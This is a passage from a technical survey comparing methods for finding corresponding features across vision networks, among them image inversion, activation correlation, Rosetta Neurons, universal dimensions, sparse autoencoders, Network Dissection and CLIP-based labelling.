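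For standard networks, the inverted images looked almost exactly like the photographs they started from. A nearly invisible change was enough to shift the network's representation, and there is little reason to expect another network to respond to the same change. The optimization took only three steps, so longer runs might have changed the images more.

The results on inverted images supported the claim. All the measures of representational similarity increased with robustness on all three collections, and more robust networks also agreed more often on the class of an inverted image.

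Results on ordinary photographs were mixed. On the full ImageNet, representations became more similar as robustness increased on every measure used, which confirms the main finding of Jones and colleagues. On the smaller collections, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness. Networks agreed less about a photograph's class as robustness increased, although networks that had converged should agree more.

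Some of this disagreement may come from lower accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 75.8 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly after standard training but only 62.8 percent at $\epsilon = 3$, and networks that make more mistakes can disagree on more images. Klabunde and colleagues calculated that networks with these accuracies could still have agreed much more. Agreement did increase somewhat relative to the range possible at these accuracies, but they consider the bottom of that range unrealistic.

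They traced the disagreement to the final classification layer, which turns the network's representation of an image into a class. When they replaced this layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, the networks in most cases agreed more than either the original robust networks or standard networks did, even though the new layers were less accurate. Apparently, the earlier layers had become alike across the robust networks, but the original final layers used their output differently.

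This is fairly good news for comparing features inside networks, since the disagreement arises after the layers of interest. But all four measures treat two representations as identical if one is a rotation of the other, so two layers could get a perfect score without sharing a single filter. The inversion might still work in that case, because it returns combinations of filters, but a search for one filter in B that matches one filter in A could fail.

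Using a robust network also has a practical drawback, because most people who compare networks are interested in the ones in use. A robust version may have learned different features from the standard network it replaces. The low scores between standard and robust networks in the STIR experiments suggest that this is a real possibility.

### From a photograph to a single feature

Inverted images and realizations come from similar procedures but contain different information. An inverted image has to reproduce a layer's whole response to one photograph. In the GoogLeNet layer that Reinbold and Westermann tested, that would mean matching 512 channels at 14 by 14 positions, or about 100,000 activations. A realization only has to activate one feature as strongly as possible while, because of the cosine term, keeping the other filters' activations comparatively low.

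The experiments with inverted images therefore measure whether two layers process photographs alike, not which feature in B corresponds to a given feature in A. Two layers could share most of their invariances without both having a detector for crosses, or share few and both have one.

It is unclear which kind of image transfers better from A to B. A realization has to meet fewer conditions, leaving more room for noise that only A responds to. It also tends to push activations beyond what photographs produce, where networks that agree on photographs may disagree. But a realization often repeats one pattern many times, and B may detect that pattern even if much of the rest of the image contains nothing B responds to. Adversarial training would probably help in both cases, because the optimizer uses the same gradients.

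An inverted image also provides a standard for success, because the experimenter can compare B's response to it with B's response to the original photograph. A realization has no correct response to check against unless the experimenter arranges one in advance, for instance by using a shuffled copy of A as B.

### Comparing how features respond to each other's images

One can also measure how strongly one feature responds to another's realization, without inverting it. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) does this within a single layer, to find features that stand apart from the rest rather than to compare networks. Such outliers often detect something the network should not rely on, such as a watermark that appears in many photographs of one class.

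To compare features $i$ and $j$, they take images that strongly excite $i$ and images that strongly excite $j$. Each kind of image gives a pair of numbers, the response of $i$ and the response of $j$. If the features detect the same thing, the two pairs should have similar proportions. The distance depends on the angle $\theta$ between the pairs:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}}.$$

It is 0 if the pairs point in the same direction. If no response is negative, its maximum is 0.71, which it reaches when each image excites only its own feature.

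This handles the example of stripes and crosses without any inversion. Suppose the picture of stripes produces a response of 5 in both detectors, and the picture of crosses produces 3 in the stripe detector and 9 in the cross detector. The pairs are $(5, 5)$ and $(3, 9)$, and the distance is 0.23. The picture of crosses is the cross detector's own visualization, and a collection of photographs might not include one like it.

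The images can be photographs or visualizations. Bykov and colleagues divide a collection of photographs into blocks and take the one from each block that activates a neuron most strongly, because the top photograph in the whole collection can mislead. In a ResNet18, for example, the output for Siberian huskies was highest for a picture of a dog sled with several dogs, and it was also high for some pictures with snowy backgrounds.

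Visualizations do not depend on what an image collection contains. Bykov and colleagues describe a unit for *Star Wars* that photographs from ImageNet failed to explain. A comparison based on those photographs would be unlikely to match this unit to its counterpart in another network, but a visualization could at least show what to look for.

The formula does not require the two features to be in the same network. One could make an image for a feature in A and another for a feature in B, then record how both features respond to both images. A's image would then not need to be at a peak in B. At Reinbold and Westermann's speed of 17.3 seconds per image, visualizing 512 filters in each of two networks would take only about five hours, and each image would then need only one pass through each network.

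However, the scale of the responses can distort this distance. Suppose the image made for A's feature produces a response of 10 in A's feature and 8 in B's, and the image made for B's feature produces 6 and 12. The pairs are $(10, 8)$ and $(6, 12)$, and the distance is 0.21. If B's responses were all ten times larger, which would not change what B's feature detects, the pairs would be $(10, 80)$ and $(6, 120)$. Both pairs would then point almost entirely in B's direction, so the distance would fall to 0.04 and the features would appear to match much better.

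When Bykov and colleagues work with photographs, they rescale each feature's activations to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the collection. The same step would put two networks on a common scale, but it would make the comparison depend on photographs again. It could also fail badly for a unit like the *Star Wars* one, because if a unit hardly responds to any photograph in the collection, its standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it greatly inflates every response.

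Another option is to divide each feature's responses by its response to its own visualization. In the example, the pairs become $(1, 0.67)$ and $(0.6, 1)$, and the distance is 0.22 whatever the scale of B. This needs no photographs, but it assumes that both visualizations came equally close to their features' highest possible responses. The noise that affects inverted images would also matter here. If A's image consists largely of patterns peculiar to A, and B's feature responds only weakly to it for that reason, the distance will be large even when both features detect the same thing in photographs.

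## Matching filters by their responses to the same photographs

A researcher can also look for counterparts without optimizing any image, by showing both networks the same photographs and pairing the filters that respond alike. This has several advantages over the 2020 proposal. The networks learned from photographs, so their responses to photographs reflect what they normally do. The images contain no noise made for one network only, B does not have to be at a peak, and each image needs just one forward pass. Researchers have found counterparts this way, first between networks of one design and later between classifiers and image generators.

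### One filter for one filter

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) examined whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same features. The study trained four such networks, all with nearly the same design as AlexNet, and each classified just under 59 percent of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly.

For filter $i$ in one network and filter $j$ in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

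$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i - \mu_i)(Y_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $X_i$ and $Y_j$ are the two filters' activations at the same position in the same image, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each filter's mean and standard deviation. The average runs over all validation photographs and all positions. Multiplying a filter's activations by a constant does not change the result.

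Comparing positions as well as images helps the method distinguish filters that detect different things. A bird detector and a branch detector may respond to the same photographs, but in different places, so their correlation stays low. Reducing each channel to one number per photograph before comparing would lose this information.

Li and colleagues paired the filters in two ways. In the first, every filter gets the partner it correlates with most, even if another filter already has that partner. In the second, every filter is used exactly once, and the pairing maximizes the total correlation. The two methods agreed for most filters, but where they differed, the one-to-one pairing often had a much lower correlation. A possible reason is that the networks have different numbers of filters for the same thing. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, one of the six gets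 an almost unrelated partner.

The table shows how many filters in the first network had no partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5. The last two columns are from a further experiment, which used a weighted sum of one network's filters to predict each filter of the other.

| Layer | Filters | No partner above 0.5 | Lowest prediction error | Error with almost no weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
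| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1, while the worst were around 0.3. In the fourth layer, only about 31 of the 384 filters had a partner that met the correlation threshold of 0.5. This threshold is lenient, since at that correlation one filter's activations account for only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

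The choice of correlation does not seem to explain these results. Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

### Groups of filters

A filter with no single match in the other network may still correspond to a combination of several filters there. This matters for the 2020 proposal because its inversion returns weighted combinations. Li and colleagues tested for such combinations by learning to predict each filter's responses in one network from a weighted sum of the filter responses in the other, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

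In the first two layers, a few filters from the other network were enough to predict a filter's responses. With a penalty that balanced accuracy against simplicity, the average was 4.7 filters in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Li and colleagues conclude that small groups of filters represent the same information in both networks, although the individual filters divide it up differently.

Prediction worked badly in the later layers. The heaviest penalty left almost no weights, so its error of about 0.5 is roughly the error from predicting nothing. The best mapping reduced that error by two thirds in the first layer but by only 13 percent in the fourth and 9 percent in the fifth.

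Li and colleagues say that they do not fully understand this failure. The later layers may have little in common, or the training of the mappings may have gone wrong. One result supports the second explanation. In every layer, a mild penalty gave a lower error than no penalty, even though a mapping without a penalty could have learned the same weights. The unpenalized mappings had therefore either not finished training or overfitted their training images.

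*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) gives matching between groups an exact definition. Take $d$ input images and write each neuron's activations on them as a vector $\mathbf{z}_v$ with $d$ entries. A group $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in the other exactly if

$$\text{span}(\mathbf{z}_X) = \text{span}(\mathbf{z}_Y),$$

that is, if the weighted sums of the first group's vectors are the same set as the weighted sums of the second group's. The reason for this choice is that the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it could get the same information from either group. An approximate version allows a small error $\epsilon$.

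A search for single partners can miss such a match, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose A has an eye detector and a fur detector, which respond to four photographs with $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1, 0)$. B has two filters that respond with $(2, 1, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 1, 2, 0)$. The eye detector's best partner is B's first filter, with a correlation of 0.71, but that filter responds just as much to fur. Twice B's first filter minus its second gives $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, which exactly reproduces the eye detector's responses, and the second minus the first reproduces the fur detector's.

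Recovering the eye detector takes a negative weight, a case that Reinbold and Westermann's recovery tests left out.

The example also exposes a weakness in the definition. Four photographs allow at most four independent response vectors, so any group of four filters with independent responses would match any other such group exactly, whatever the filters detect. A match between groups is informative only when there are far more images than filters. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) more generally questions whether the measure tracks similarity accurately.

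### Rosetta Neurons

Networks of one design, trained on one task, are the easy case. In 2023, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for counterparts across eight networks that differed in design and purpose. Five of them analyse images: a ResNet50 trained on labels, two networks trained with the label-free method DINO, a label-free transformer called MAE, and a version of CLIP. The other three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture. The procedure has five steps:

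1. Generate images with a GAN, record its activation maps, and feed the images to an analysing network, recording its maps as well.
2. Resize each pair of maps to the same dimensions and compute the correlation over all images and positions, for units in any layer of either network.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
4. Repeat this for several analysing networks with the same GAN, and keep the GAN units that have a partner in every one of them.
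5. Group units that duplicate one another, using the same test of mutual closeness within the GAN.

Allowing matches between different layers makes sense because a transformer may detect in its tenth block what a ResNet detects in its second. With 1,600 generated images, the procedure typically produced around 50 concepts. For pictures of the tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands, the concepts included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone.

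Fifty is a small number for networks with tens of thousands of units, but a concept counts only if it appears in every network compared. Each concept can also correspond to several units.

Step 3 sets no minimum correlation, so even two unrelated networks would produce at least one mutual match, because the highest correlation in the table is always the highest in both its row and its column. The number of mutual matches therefore needs a baseline, which only later work provided.

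Dravid and colleagues use the matches to translate an image from an analysing network to a GAN. They record the activation maps the image produces in the analysing network's matched units, then adjust the GAN's input numbers until its matched units produce similar maps. With a GAN trained on cats, this turned photographs of dogs into cats in the same poses. The method also turned sketches and cartoons into realistic images with a similar layout.

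Adding the matches also helped a GAN reconstruct photographs, raising the average SSIM on 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 0.340 to 0.365. The gain is small, but it shows that the matched units carry usable information about the image.

Optimizing an image for a single matched pair gives something close to a feature visualization. Starting from different random inputs produces several images that activate the same unit, and these can show what the unit detects. For example, one unit that seemed to respond to hats turned out to respond to the colour red. This method finds matches first and then uses images to help explain them, whereas the 2020 proposal uses images to find the matches.

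### Bigger networks share a smaller fraction

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version of the method to much larger language models and vision transformers. Two neurons matched only if each was the other's closest match. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model and compared that model's neurons with those of three families of networks that analyse images, including DINOv2.

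The number of matches $R$ followed a power law in the number of neurons $N$:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7.$$

An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more matches, but the matches make up a smaller share of their neurons. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, a factor of 15. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the number of matches grows about fivefold over that range, so the share of neurons with a counterpart falls by about two-thirds.

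Two controls provide the missing baseline. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. Dravid and colleagues also shuffled the positions in one network's activations, which preserved each neuron's range of values but meant that its activations no longer corresponded to the same inputs as its partner's. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Most matches in trained networks therefore reflect shared responses to the images, not the size of the table.

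The matched neurons also appeared more likely to respond to a single visual feature. GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images, judged whether one feature explained all of the 20 images that most excited each neuron. In larger networks, it found such a feature more often for matched neurons and less often for unmatched ones. Its judgments are imperfect, since in a separate check it picked out which new images would excite a neuron with 79 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50.

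The proposed explanation is superposition: the most important features each get a nearly clean neuron, and the rest have to share. Let $s$ be the ratio of a feature's contribution to everything else in the neuron that represents it best. If the mixtures are unrelated between two networks, the correlation between their best neurons for that feature is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/s_A)(1 + 1/s_B)}}.$$

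If the ratio is 4 in both networks, the correlation is 0.8. It falls to 0.5 if the ratio is 1 and to 0.2 if the ratio is 1/4.

On this account, B may represent the feature even when the correlation is low, because the two networks may mix it with different things. This could explain many of the unmatched filters in the middle layers of Li and colleagues' networks, although nobody has checked.

The power law follows if the importance of features falls off steadily and making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. Give the feature ranked $r$ an importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and let the network maximize

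$$\sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $\kappa N$ is a budget for clean neurons that grows with the size of the network. The number of features above any fixed level of cleanness then grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. This is a model of what a network might do, not a derivation from how training works. It also does not fit every network: DINOv3 showed no steady growth in matches, possibly because its training constrains the inner layers.

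### Dimensions shared by 162 models

Single neurons may be the wrong unit for comparing very different networks. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models without matching neurons. They ran each model on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded its representations in the layer before the output.

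For every model they built a table $S$ of how similarly it represents each pair of photographs, and then approximated the table with 50 dimensions:

$$S \approx W W^T, \qquad W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ corresponds to one dimension and lists how strongly each photograph belongs to it. One column might have high values for animals, another for red things. All models were given the same photographs, so their columns can be compared directly even if one model has 512 units in the layer and another has 2,048.

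For every pair of models, Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions one to one, then averaged each dimension's agreement with its matches in the other 161 models. The scores were corrected for chance, so that 0 means no more agreement than between shuffled columns, and ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeating the calculation on a single model does not return identical dimensions, so the agreement between repeats, typically 0.84, is a fairer ceiling than perfect agreement. The most widely shared dimension reached 64 percent of that ceiling.

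Most models had a mixture of shared and private dimensions. People who looked at the top photographs for each dimension found no common theme in 78 percent of the least shared dimensions and 4 percent of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped photographs by the kind of object, sometimes along with a similar appearance.

This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that agreement was highest in the first layer, where filters detect edges and colours. They compared layers with one another, while the 2026 ranking covers dimensions within one late layer.

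Removing a private dimension worsened the reconstruction of a model's similarity table about as much as removing a shared one. A researcher who translated only the features with good counterparts would therefore miss a substantial part of how each network organizes images.

Surprisingly, among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet task, convolutional networks, transformers and other designs did not differ significantly in how much they shared. Neither the number of parameters nor accuracy predicted how much a model shared. This is encouraging for comparing different designs, at least close to the output.

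### One set of concepts for several models

The methods so far take each network as it is and look for matches afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds the correspondence in from the start. Where an ordinary sparse autoencoder serves one network, the universal version learns a single set of concepts $Z$ for several, and a separate decoder $D^{(j)}$ for each network $j$ must reconstruct that network's activations from it:

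$$\hat{A}^{(j)} = Z\,D^{(j)}.$$

When concept 40 is active for an image, row 40 of A's decoder gives a direction among A's units, and row 40 of B's decoder gives one among B's. These two rows are the kind of pair the 2020 proposal was meant to find, a feature in A and its counterpart in B. Neither has to correspond to a single filter.

Every concept gets a row in every decoder, even if only one network uses it, so having a row in both decoders doesn't show that a concept is shared. To find out how much is shared, one has to check whether each concept is active for the same images when computed from A's activations alone and from B's alone, and whether it helps to reconstruct both. Adding a network also requires further training, whereas correlations can be computed right away.

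### Whether the choice of images matters

All of these matches depend on the images used to produce them. In Reinbold and Westermann's example of stripes and crosses, the collection had no crosses, but including a few rare patterns may not be enough either.

Suppose two filters both respond to fur with a value of 5, and one of them also responds to spider webs with a value of 9. Fur appears at 10 percent of positions in the photographs. If webs appear at 0.1 percent of positions, the correlation between the filters' responses is 0.98, and the filters look nearly equivalent. If webs appear at 5 percent, the correlation drops to 0.57, even though the filters haven't changed. A visualization of the filter that responds to both would probably show a web, since webs produce its strongest response.

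Correlation weights each pattern by how often it occurs and how strongly the filters respond to it. This is reasonable for many purposes, because a difference that affects one position in a thousand rarely changes what a network does. But correlation is a poor measure of how filters respond to rare patterns, and it could easily match a unit like the *Star Wars* one with a filter that shares only its responses to common patterns.

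Li and colleagues' design does not address the problem, because they used a single collection of the same kind of photographs as the networks were trained on. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* explicitly defines a match in terms of the chosen inputs, so a match holds only for those inputs. The first Rosetta Neurons were found using only 1,600 images, all of which a GAN had to be able to produce.

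The most direct test comes from the 2026 study of neuron populations, in which Dravid and colleagues matched the neurons of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 twice, once with real images and once with generated ones. With 25,000 images or more, the generated images produced about 93 percent as many matches as the real ones. The overlap between the two sets of matches, measured as the number in both divided by the number in either, was about 0.8. This means that about 86 of every 100 matches from real images also appeared with generated ones.

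That is good evidence that the matches are not an accident of one collection. But generated images imitate real ones, so both sets probably contain much the same patterns, and the same ones are likely to be rare in both.

Mahner and colleagues went further and replaced their tidy pictures of objects with ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered rooms and from odd angles. The ranking of models from most to least universal stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This shows that the models' average scores are fairly stable, but a comparison of features would need individual dimensions to have the same matches with both sets of images, which the correlation does not establish.

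A stronger test would match filters on one collection of images and then check the pairs on images chosen to expose differences between them, such as each filter's own visualization. If a pair has a correlation of 0.98 on photographs but the first filter barely responds to the second's visualization, the photographs probably didn't reveal a difference between the filters, as with the spider web.

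### Whether B has a counterpart to find

The assumption that B has a counterpart for a single filter seems right in early layers but mostly wrong in middle layers, where filters differed even between two networks of the same design. Reinbold and Westermann also tested a middle layer of GoogLeNet, so a test between two GoogLeNets could fail there because filters lack single counterparts, even if the inversion worked well.

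Matching combinations of filters improves the odds of finding a counterpart, but by an unknown amount. Combinations clearly helped in the first two layers of Li and colleagues' networks. In deeper layers, the predictions were too poor to show whether combinations help, but superposition gives a reason to expect that many apparently missing features are present in a mixed form.

The choice of feature probably matters as much as the choice of layer. Both 2026 studies found that features with counterparts tend to make sense to a human or machine judge. People who visualize a network usually pick features that look clear, so they should find counterparts more often than the averages suggest. Someone comparing every filter in a layer would find many without a counterpart.

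Mutual matching could be adapted to catch some of the false matches that the inversion would return. After translating a feature from A to B, one could make an image for the result in B and translate it back to A. If this does not recover the original feature, either the feature has no reliable counterpart in B or the images failed to convey it. The check needs no photographs, but it roughly doubles the computation and cannot distinguish between these two causes.

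Activation matching could also provide the known correct matches that the 2020 proposal lacks. In the first layer of Li and colleagues' networks, many filters have a partner in another network whose responses correlate with theirs at close to 1. One could generate an image for such a filter in the first network, invert it in the second, and check whether the result is the known partner. If the method fails on these pairs, the reason cannot be that the second network lacks a matching filter.

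## Comparing filters by appearance, labels and text embeddings

Two filters can respond similarly to thousands of photographs without anyone knowing what they detect. Comparing their concepts requires interpreting the filters, which can be done using a person's judgment of their visualizations, a collection of labelled pictures, or a third network trained on captioned images. Researchers could also use these methods to check a match found by inversion, because they rely on different evidence.

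### Detectors that look alike

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that similar features form across networks and tasks, a claim they call universality. As visual evidence, they show two kinds of detector found in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. Curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries, each most strongly at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth patterns on the other, which seems to help a network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They also found a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

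They call this evidence anecdotal and suspect that universality is true, but leave open whether most features recur across networks, as these low-level ones do. Both kinds of detector come from early layers, where *Convergent Learning* also found the best matches between single filters, so the detectors don't show whether a filter from the middle of GoogLeNet has a counterpart in other networks. If universality held at every level, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look up the filters of each new network in it. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to study a few important networks one at a time.

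Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also warn that two features, such as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies, can correlate highly and still differ in an important way. Someone judging by appearance could also confuse the two, since an image made for the body detector may consist mostly of fur.

For the curve detectors in GoogLeNet, they therefore used much more than visualizations. They looked at photographs that excite the filters strongly and moderately, drew artificial curves, and rotated photographs until one detector's response faded and its neighbour's grew. They also traced how the network builds these detectors from simpler ones and how later layers use them, and they reproduced the detectors by setting weights by hand. They had not yet compared networks this carefully, which would mean characterizing a feature in each network and then checking that it connects to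 other features through similar weights.

The artificial curves would make a good test of an inverted match. If the inversion pairs a curve detector in A with a feature in B, one could draw curves at many angles and plot both responses. If A's filter responds most at 30° and B's feature at 75°, the inversion has found a curve detector for the wrong angle. The test requires an idea of what to draw, and drawing dogs' heads is more laborious than drawing curves, although a 3D model of a dog could supply views from different angles.

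Looking at images can reveal features that methods starting from a list of concepts might miss. For example, nobody had predicted high-low frequency detectors, and people could recognize them only after studying what excites them.

### Following channels through retraining

In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) took a version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on faces, on flowers, or on cats and dogs. Each channel keeps its number during retraining, so they knew from the start which channels corresponded and could compare each channel's visualizations from before and after. They published about 30,000 images covering 7,280 channels.

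In the lower layers, most channels kept their pattern and changed only in the colours they responded to most strongly. In the middle layers, some detectors for parts of animal faces became detectors for parts of human faces. The higher layers changed most, and characteristic facial features appeared in their visualizations after training on only 100 to 600 pictures. The repeating patterns in the channels' visualizations ranged from 4 to about 120 pixels in size, and each stayed about the same size during training.

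For a test that inverts a network's images in a retrained copy of it, these results suggest that the known answers are more reliable in the lower layers. There, inverting an image made for channel 17 of the original should return channel 17 of the copy. In the higher layers, channel 17 may soon detect something else as the copy is retrained, so returning a different channel would not necessarily be an error.

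Some channels look too similar to compare by eye. In networks trained on the small collections of flowers or of cats and dogs, many channels in the higher layers had visualizations that Szabó and colleagues often could not tell apart. They think the channels really are redundant, though the optimization might have made them look more alike than they are.

They also warn that people tend to make up stories about ambiguous images, and recommend following visual impressions with measurements. One of their own checks, on channels of the network retrained on faces, shows why. They made a second set of visualizations with a generator of realistic faces, and the two sets often showed the same unusual facial features. But some properties that appeared consistently over many runs, such as the person's gender, turned out to be artifacts of the optimization.

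### Overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, replaces the viewer's impression with pictures in which people have outlined and named what they show. It enlarges a filter's activation map to the size of the picture and keeps only the positions with high activations. It then compares this mask $M$ with a labelled region $L$ by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together:

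$$\text{IoU}(M, L) = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is the Jaccard similarity applied to areas. Suppose a filter responds strongly at 60 positions, a labelled dog covers 100, and 40 positions belong to both. Together they cover 120 positions, so the score is 40/120, or 0.33. The filter gets the label with the highest score, if that score is high enough.

Networks can then be compared by the labels their filters receive, even if they have different numbers of filters or order them differently. Li, Jeong and colleagues (2024) explain in *CAN* that the number of different concepts with at least one filter indicates how much of the visual world a network covers. But these counts do not match individual filters across networks. Two networks might each have 30 filters labelled "dog", with most responding to muzzles in one network and to fur in the other.

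The meaning comes entirely from the people who drew and named the regions, and their work is expensive. If the label set has no name for a feature, such as a high-low frequency detector, the filter gets either no label or the label of something that often appears where it responds. Scoring one filter at a time also misses features that a network spreads over several filters. *Zoom In* describes how GoogLeNet has a car detector in one middle layer and, in the next layer, spreads its information over filters that mainly detect dogs. A count of car filters would drop between these layers even though the network still carries the information.

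Network Dissection could provide a rough check on the inversion. One would add up B's activation maps using the recovered weights, then test whether the combined map overlaps the same labelled regions as the original filter's map in A. A clear mismatch, such as wheels in A and faces in B, would cast doubt on the pair, but agreement on a label like "dog" would be weak support because many other candidates could match it too.

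### Where the same concepts appear

In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues used the same overlap score to compare two networks' masks with each other, without labelled regions. Their three networks, YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, locate objects in photographs. They have quite different designs, but all learned from the MS COCO image collection.

For each layer, they approximated the activations with a small number of recurring patterns. Each pattern is a weighted combination of channels and produces a mask for every image. They extracted five patterns per layer from 100 portraits of celebrities and measured the overlap on another 100. In the best-matching layers, every pattern had a counterpart in the other two networks, and the researchers could name all five:

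| Named afterwards as | YOLOv5 and SSD | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | SSD and Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 49% | 52% | 48% |
| Upper face | 69% | 65% | 53% |
| Lower face | 66% | 49% | 39% |
| Neck | 51% | 73% | 48% |
| Background | 61% | 82% | 63% |

Some of these matches are less certain than the names suggest. SSD's pattern for the lower face overlapped almost equally with Faster R-CNN's patterns for the lower face (38.9 percent) and the upper face (38.5 percent). Portraits also tend to show the face in a similar place, so two masks may overlap partly because they cover the same area of the frame.

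The scores depend on how strong a response has to be to count as part of the mask. Under a much stricter threshold, the overlap between YOLOv5 and SSD fell from 69 to 40 percent for the upper face and from 61 to 6 percent for the background.

The results were less clear for people in the varied scenes of MS COCO. The researchers extracted ten patterns per layer, and some had no clear meaning or no counterpart. They could still identify patterns for legs, heads and background in all three networks. They recommend using similar pictures for such comparisons, but this is an easier problem than comparing networks that have to handle all sorts of photographs.

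In a second experiment, Mikriukov and colleagues chose legs, heads and torsos as the concepts to compare. They used YOLOv5's activations to find patches showing these concepts in photographs, cut the patches out and pasted them onto random noise. For each layer of each network, they trained a simple classifier to separate the activations for one concept from other activations. The classifier's weights form a concept activation vector, the direction in which activations change when the concept is present. To compare two layers, they measured how closely each layer's activations for 200 test photographs aligned with that layer's vector, then correlated the two sets of measurements.

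Similarity between layers depended mainly on their relative depth. SSD has 21 convolutional layers in this comparison and YOLOv5 has 55, so the tenth layer of SSD would tend to resemble a layer about halfway through YOLOv5 rather than its tenth. Faster R-CNN was an exception because it represented the same concepts both near its beginning and in its middle. Matching relative depth is a reasonable way to choose a layer in B for the 2020 proposal, at least between convolutional networks.

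Concept activation vectors would also allow a more precise check than an overlap score. They have one weight per channel, as a target objective does. If A's feature detects heads, one could train a vector for heads in B and measure its angle to the feature that the inversion returns. A moderate angle would not prove the match wrong, because the direction that best separates heads from other things may differ from the one that a visualization of heads maximizes.

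### Labels from a network trained on captions

Li, Jeong and colleagues take their labels from CLIP instead of asking people to outline objects. Their tool, Concept-Aligned Neurons, starts from a list of words and a collection of unlabelled images. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and the tool records the highest activation of each filter in the network under study on each image. The tool assigns a word to a filter if the filter's strong activations and the word's high scores tend to fall on the same images, and it can assign several words to one filter.

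The tool arranges the words in a hierarchy, so a user can compare two networks at the level of "animal", "dog" or a single breed. In one case, the researchers trained one ResNet-50 on artificial objects and another on natural ones. Both had filters for underwater scenes, which a comparison at the level of "underwater" would have counted as the same. But the first network's filters were associated with words such as "snorkel" and "oxygen mask", and the second's with "anemone fish" and "sea slug".

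These labels describe a filter's behaviour on a particular set of images. When the researchers used adversarial examples, an ordinary ResNet-50 had no filter labelled "seat", while a robust one still had filters labelled as barber chairs and rocking chairs. The ordinary network presumably still had its chair detectors, but the altered images no longer activated them.

CLIP's labels also reflect the captions it was trained on. Some filters that respond to dogs were strongly associated with the names Tyson, Leo and Bailey, probably because people caption pictures of their dogs with the dogs' names. CLIP matched other animal pictures with vague words such as "juvenile" and "adult". Two filters that share the word "Bailey" may well both detect dogs, but a person has to look at the images to check.

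The method needs no outlined regions, so it would be an easy way to catch gross errors in an inverted match. However, it does not account for where in the image the filter responds.

### Comparing filters without naming them

CLIP represents both images and text as vectors, or embeddings, and places related things close together. Two filters can therefore be compared in this space even if no word describes them. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, do this in three steps:

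1. Find the photographs that excite a filter most, about 30 of them.
2. Crop each one to the part that matters for the filter's response.
3. Embed the crops with a CLIP-like network and average the resulting vectors.

The average, $\boldsymbol{\vartheta}$, represents the filter. The similarity of two filters is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. To compare whole networks, Dreyer and colleagues find the most similar filter in B for every filter in A and average the results:

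$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_a, \boldsymbol{\vartheta}_b).$$

The score depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose A has only a dog filter, and B has a dog filter and a car filter. If the two dog filters have a similarity of 0.9, and A's dog filter and B's car filter have a similarity of 0.2, the score from A to B is 0.9. The score from B to A is only 0.55, because B's car filter has no good counterpart in A.

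In a comparison of two ResNet-50 networks, both had filters for birds. The network with less training had a filter for a mop-like texture, which it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The network with more training had a separate filter for the Komondor. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) also compares networks by their visual concepts rather than by a single overall score.

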